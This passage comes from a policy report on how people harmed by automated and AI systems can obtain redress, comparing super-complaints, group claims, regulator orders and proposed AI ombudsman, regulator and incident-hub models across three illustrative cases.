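A super-complaint lets a government-designated consumer body, such as Which? or Citizens Advice, tell a regulator that something in a market is harming consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority must say within 90 days what it will do about the complaint.

An ombudsman can also refer a pattern to a regulator. Both powers were used over the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover people's loan repayments if they fell ill or lost their job. Citizens Advice made a super-complaint in September 2005. In July 2008, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which was receiving large numbers of complaints about the same practices, asked the financial regulator to step in. The regulator made new rules telling firms to look for the causes of complaints and consider contacting customers who had not complained, but these did not take effect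 until December 2010, more than five years after the super-complaint. The banks challenged the rules in court and lost, and firms eventually paid out more than £38 billion.

A super-complaint would suit case C. Which? could gather 500 accounts of bad financial advice from chatbots and demand a public answer, though none of the savers would get a decision on their own loss. A super-complaint would not suit case A, because job applicants are not consumers, or case B, because a state benefit is not a market. If British charities had a similar right to complain about public services, Advice NI could have used it for the families who flew through Dublin, but an answer after 90 days would have come too late to help most of them. In Australia, the scheme ran for almost three more years after the first public outcry, so a deadline for a reasoned answer on whether it was legal could have made a great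 difference.

In Australia, the most important referral would have been to a tribunal rather than a regulator. In early 2017, the ombudsman could have pressed for a ruling on income averaging. If the tribunal had publicly agreed with Carney, the agency would have found it very hard to restart the system. The royal commission also recommended publishing important first-level rulings on social security, which would let later claimants and journalists find them.

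### Group claims

In Australia, a group claim decides the rights of everyone affected who doesn't opt out, so people can benefit without having complained. The Robodebt claim settled in 2020 for A$112 million on top of the refunds, or about A$280 each for around 400,000 people before legal costs. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence emerged of what officials had known.

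The claim brought people money but did not stop the scheme, which had ended before the settlement. The two women's individual cases did more to end it.

British law makes such claims difficult outside competition law. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court refused to let one man claim compensation from Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, because he had not shown what each of them had suffered. The applicants in case A would face the same problem, since some of them would not have got an interview even with a fair score. EU countries must let approved organisations bring group claims for consumers, and these can cover breaches of the AI Act. But a rejected job applicant is again unlikely to count as a consumer.

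### Orders to stop a system and repay everyone

Some regulators can order an organisation to stop using a system. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure and several related organisations to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check staff attendance. The order protected more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres, whether or not they had objected.

This power would have mattered most in the British case. HMRC opened thousands of enquiries in the second half of October 2025, and an order to keep paying people while it investigated would have spared many of those families. The ICO can make such orders about personal data. When Open Rights Group asked why it had not opened a formal investigation, the ICO replied that it was considering the information and was in contact with HMRC (The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*). Even a fast regulator would probably not have acted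 before HMRC did, so a rule requiring departments to contact people before suspending their payments would protect them more reliably. Such a rule would let some people who have left the country collect another month or two of benefit, but the cost would be modest at £27.05 a week for a first child.

A regulator that can order repayment can help people who never noticed the harm. In December 2022 the CFPB ordered the US bank Wells Fargo to pay customers more than $2 billion for a range of failings that affected over 16 million accounts. One failing was a faulty automated filter that had frozen more than a million accounts on suspicion of fraud. The bank had to identify the customers it owed, and they did not have to apply. This power would have been most useful in the Netherlands in August 2017, when the ombudsman had already identified 232 families but could only ask the government to compensate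 them.

Compensating everyone affected by an error works best when the loss is a sum of money in the organisation's own records. In case B, the department could list every family whose payments had stopped because of the same faulty match, and pay them all. The vendor in case A could rescore every CV, but the employers would have filled the jobs by then, and no record shows who would have been hired if the scores had been correct.

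## Proposals for an AI ombudsman, an AI regulator or a central incident hub

In most sectors, no British body can both compensate people harmed by an AI system and order an organisation to stop using it. Several organisations have proposed new bodies that would do one or the other, or at least count the harms.

The official view in Britain used to be that the country did not need a new AI regulator. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, concluded that existing regulators should adapt to AI instead, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*. The committee supported a plan to give an advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a basis in law, but the government never carried it out.

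### An ombudsman for AI

The idea of an AI ombudsman comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). People harmed by an AI system would complain to the ombudsman, who would either resolve the complaint or direct them to the right regulator. The ombudsman would also tell regulators about patterns in the complaints, so they could see harms as they occurred. Existing regulators would remain and receive more money and a common set of powers.

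There was some public demand for a route like this. In a survey that the institute published with the Alan Turing Institute in June 2023, 59% of people said that clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable with AI. This shows support for appeals in general, though, which an employer or department could offer without an ombudsman.

The institute asked the government only to "explore the value" of an ombudsman. An ombudsman's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether companies had to take part and obey its decisions, because firms such as Ryanair have left voluntary schemes that ruled against them. Neither the Conservative government of the time nor its Labour successor has created an AI ombudsman.

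### A single regulator or an independent watchdog

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights revived part of the idea when it called for a single AI oversight body, set up by law and independent of government. Anyone could take a concern about AI to it. It would monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish companies that broke the rules. It could also take systems off the market, and high-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, as Rijo explains. The committee objects that nobody co-ordinates the existing regulators, which suggests it expects them to stay.

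The powers described in the committee's press notice apply to companies. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that people should have avenues of redress when something goes wrong, but a fine does not compensate anybody. The regulator is also part of a much larger bill, which would ban some uses of AI and any very powerful systems that risk escaping human control. Ministers who reject those bans might shelve the whole bill, although a central contact point for complaints does not depend on the bans.

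Open Rights Group had called for a watchdog eleven days earlier. It would be independent of government and industry, accountable to Parliament and adequately funded, and could block AI deployments and require audits (MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group*, 2026). The proposal comes from a report on AI in the public sector, with forewords by Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs (Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*). Accountability to Parliament matters most in cases like B, where the organisation running the faulty system is part of the government that would otherwise control the watchdog's budget.

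### A central place for incident reports

Two proposals from 2024 concern incident reports and would not give anybody redress. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted the science department to collect reports of AI incidents. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, argued that the government should not have to learn about new harms from the news. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, and some regulators would collect reports in their own sectors, but nobody had an up-to-date picture of incidents across all sectors.

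Shaffer Shane recommended that the government take three steps. It would start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish descriptions of the algorithms they use. It would ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. It would also build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database that could eventually collect reports from every British regulator. One harm the government might miss, according to the paper, is an AI system wrongly stopping people's benefits.

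Andy Burnham abolished the department when he became prime minister in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). The database does not appear to exist either. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents such as the Hugging Face breach and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps it identified.

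The American proposal, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It recommends what it calls a federated system, in which one central authority would set minimum requirements for reports and agencies in each sector would adapt them. A hospital regulator and a transport regulator could then run separate databases but still compare their contents. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Other individuals and groups could report voluntarily, and the public and journalists would have an easy way to do so. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents and recommend changes, much as accident investigators do in transport.

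Dixon and Frase wanted all of these channels because each misses some incidents. They found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had left out incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Public databases miss many incidents that the press doesn't cover. Dixon and Frase did not specify exactly which incidents companies should have to report, and left that for later work.

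The United States has not built this system. California and New York have made some of the proposed reporting compulsory, but only for developers of the most powerful models. Dixon and Frase warned that relying on states would probably produce inconsistent data, though the two states do share a definition of an incident.

### The case for keeping the existing regulators

When three regulators appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, another big industry that can do great good and great damage. She said nobody would dream of doing without a medicines regulator.

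Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that if AI is like electricity, a general-purpose technology, it makes sense to leave it to the regulators of the sectors where its effects are greatest, but if it is more like pharmaceuticals, it may need its own regulator. He thought Ofcom understood its sectors well, and said that it would want any co-ordinating body to delegate matters within its expertise. That body would then have to sort out products that cross boundaries, such as a companion chatbot that people use for therapy.

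Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC said that the government should first fund existing regulators adequately, including for joint work. She accepted that less regulated areas, such as social security, might need something more. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before its spending review, but she said it had not done so with the EHRC. William Malcolm of the ICO pointed to new powers that would let his office compel witnesses and make a company pay for an independent technical report on its system. These powers could give the ICO some of the technical evidence that people expect a new regulator to collect.

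All three had an interest in keeping their remits, but the electricity comparison fits case A quite well. The hardest question there is whether an employer can justify marking applicants down for childcare gaps, which is a question about discrimination whether a person or an AI reads the CV. The comparison fits case C less well, because the saver's chatbot does not belong to a sector. Breeze also said that Ofcom has no powers over the "upstream layer", meaning the models on which companies build their products. Better co-ordination would not solve that problem, because no regulator has those powers.

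The regulators did not describe a co-ordinating body in detail. A useful one would receive complaints on behalf of all of them, make each regulator accept the cases that belong to it, and keep common statistics.

### What the government has said

In July 2024 the King's Speech promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Rijo notes that there was still no AI bill by October 2026. In a letter dated 23 September, Narayan (2026) says that the government is examining how existing institutions need to respond and is keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. This leaves open the possibility of an ombudsman, a regulator or a hub without committing the government to any of them.

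The government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposal is overdue. In a letter of 1 December, Open Rights Group and nine other signatories urged Burnham to guarantee an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold companies and public bodies to account.

The government must also respond to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, normally by mid-January 2027. The committee says no single approach is sufficient and suggests combining five, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a framework of digital rights with remedies. It also wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

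Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* describes a hearing where executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence alongside the minister. Tech companies said they would welcome greater harmonisation of international standards. Common standards would help with models that companies sell everywhere, but a British parent whose benefit has stopped would still need somebody in Britain to deal with the complaint.

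### How each option would handle the three cases

The table applies the same five questions to each proposal. "If" marks something that Parliament would have to settle.

| Option | One place to complain? | Can it order redress? | Is the provider within reach? | Are reports pooled? | Can it stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ombudsman | Yes | If its decisions are binding | If providers must join | Complaints only | No |
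| Single AI regulator | Yes | If it gets that power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent watchdog | If it takes complaints | If it gets that power | If its audits cover suppliers | If it takes reports | Yes |
| British incident hub | No | No | Through the regulators | Yes | No |
| Federated reporting | No | No | Yes, for reports | Yes, in a common format | No |
| Existing regulators with a co-ordinating body | Yes, if it runs a front desk | Only where a member already can | Only where a member already can | If the law lets them share | Only where a member already can |

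**Case A.** The single regulator would do most for future applicants. It could make the software company test its tool for bias against people with childcare gaps, and take the tool off the market until the company corrected it. Every employer that used the tool would benefit. A watchdog with the power to block the tool could do much the same. The applicant who complained would get nothing from either body unless Parliament let it order compensation.

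An ombudsman could award that applicant compensation even though the job has gone. If one interview in ten leads to an offer, and the job was worth £10,000 more to the applicant than the work they found instead, compensation for the lost chance would be about £1,000. An ombudsman who asks what is fair and reasonable could also uphold a complaint about a tool that rejects two-column CVs, which a tribunal probably could not. But this would give applicants a right to have their CVs read sensibly, which they have never had against human recruiters, and employers would reasonably want Parliament to decide openly whether to create it.

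A co-ordinating body would pass the discrimination complaint to the EHRC, which does not settle individual complaints. The incident hub and the federated system could reveal the fault if the software company or enough employers reported it, but neither would help the applicant.

In Case B, a tribunal can already restore the parent's benefit, but the parent has nobody to stop the faulty match, or to deal with the appeal, the incorrect record and the request for an apology together. A co-ordinating body could do the second job by opening one file and sending each part to the right office. An AI ombudsman would largely duplicate the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, although the parent could reach it without an MP's help.

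A regulator or watchdog could stop the data match only if its powers covered such matching. A law about "AI" might not cover a program that compares two lists by fixed rules. Parliament could avoid this gap by giving the body power over automated decisions generally.

Approval before launch might not have helped the families whose child benefit HMRC wrongly stopped. HMRC's pilot looked successful on average, so a watchdog would have noticed the problem only if it had asked for Northern Ireland's results separately. The British incident hub might have received no warning, because HMRC saw no rise in complaints and so might not have recorded any incidents.

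In Case C, only an ombudsman that chatbot companies had to join, or a regulator with an ombudsman's powers, would give the saver a decision and possibly some money. The co-ordinating body would have nowhere to send the complaint. The hub could group the saver's loss with similar ones if the company or a regulator reported it. The federated system would let the saver report it directly.

If a regulator could stop an AI system only by taking it off the market, acting against a general-purpose chatbot that gives bad investment tips would also take it away from millions of people who use it for other things. The regulator would need a narrower power, such as ordering the company to stop the chatbot recommending particular investments until the company had tested the advice.

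The provider may also be abroad. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the largest technology companies have a lot at stake in Britain, and that smaller, riskier services outside the country are harder to influence. Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to such a service, but as of February it had not yet tested this power. An ombudsman would also struggle to collect an award from a company with no British assets. Parliament could require chatbot companies above a certain size to appoint a British representative who is liable for awards.

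### Objections to a new body

People already struggle to choose among regulators and ombudsmen, and a new body might give them one more to choose from. The applicant in case A may not know that software was involved, and so would have no reason to contact a body with "AI" in its name. Defenders can reply that the new body would spare people the choice if every other body had to forward complaints to it. It would also have to accept complaints from people who know only that a decision seems wrong, and ask the organisation itself whether an automated system played a part. Without these duties, the objections seem right.

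An AI ombudsman's remit could also overlap with those of existing ombudsmen. If a bank's chatbot had given the bad advice in case C, the saver might have to choose between the Financial Ombudsman Service and the AI ombudsman. Parliament could prevent this by limiting the AI ombudsman to complaints that no other ombudsman can take. The AI ombudsman would then handle case A and the original case C, and the Financial Ombudsman Service would handle the complaint about the bank.

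A central body might know a lot about AI but little about hiring, benefits or investments. That is a good reason not to let it decide every case, but a weaker reason not to have one, because much of the technical work is the same in every sector. Ofcom can afford its own AI specialists, but the EHRC is short of money. A shared technical team could test a recruitment tool for the EHRC, which would then decide whether the results amount to discrimination.

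New bodies also take time to set up. In October 2026 Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, said he shared concerns about how long the government's new digital regulator would take, but could not say when it would be ready, according to CP24's *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator* (2026). Waiting for a new body would not help people whom AI systems harm before it opens, so the delay is a reason to pay existing regulators for extra work in the meantime, as Stephenson wanted.

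An incident hub without powers might collect reports that lead to no action. NASA's reporting system for pilots shows that a body without enforcement powers can get hazards corrected, but it has a powerful aviation regulator behind it. A British hub could have a modest power to require regulators to respond publicly to its warnings. In the United States, the transport secretary must reply within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and cannot punish anyone. A regulator that had to explain in public why it was ignoring a warning about a recruitment tool would find it harder to leave the problem unaddressed.

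A single AI regulator would both monitor harms and punish companies, which may deter staff from confiding in it. The usual answer is for the regulator to receive compulsory reports while a separate hub receives voluntary ones and withholds the senders' names. The regulator might then have to investigate a fault that the hub already understood. This duplication is probably worth accepting if nobody would report the fault otherwise, but the hub would need an exception to confidentiality when there is immediate danger to life.

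### What could be combined

Most of the proposals are compatible because they cover different jobs. A co-ordinating body could receive complaints and direct them to the right organisation, an ombudsman could decide complaints that no other body can, regulators could stop faulty systems, and a separate hub could look for patterns in incident reports. The power to stop systems could go to one new regulator or to several existing ones, but giving both the new regulator and an existing one that power over the same system would risk disputes about who should act.

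| Part | What it needs in law | Staff | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared front desk | A duty on other bodies to forward complaints, permission to share them, and time limits that stop when the person first complains | Caseworkers who know every regulator's remit | One reference number per complaint, and the person's consent to share it |
| AI ombudsman | Compulsory membership, binding awards and a power to demand records | Investigators, with some technical help | Records of each decision and the system's part in it |
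| Power to stop a system | A power to suspend all or part of its use, with a quick appeal | Engineers and lawyers | Test results and access to the system |
| Incident hub | Compulsory reports from companies, protection for voluntary ones and a right to a public reply | Analysts and investigators | The provider, version, use and date of each incident, and figures on how much people use the system |

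The ombudsman need not be very large. Suppose, using invented figures, that it received 10,000 complaints a year that no other ombudsman could take, and that each investigator could resolve 100 a year. It would need 100 investigators, who might cost £8 million a year at £80,000 each, including overheads. That is less than half of the EHRC's budget, though AI-written complaints could increase the caseload. A levy on companies could pay for the ombudsman, as one does for the Financial Ombudsman Service.

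Some of the work could begin without an Act of Parliament. Departments could start reporting their own AI incidents, as Shaffer Shane proposed, and regulators could agree on common labels for complaints and ask people for permission to pass them on. Binding awards against employers and chatbot companies would need legislation, as would a duty on those companies to keep records of what their systems decided or advised. That duty should start before the ombudsman opens, so that the records exist when its first investigators need them.
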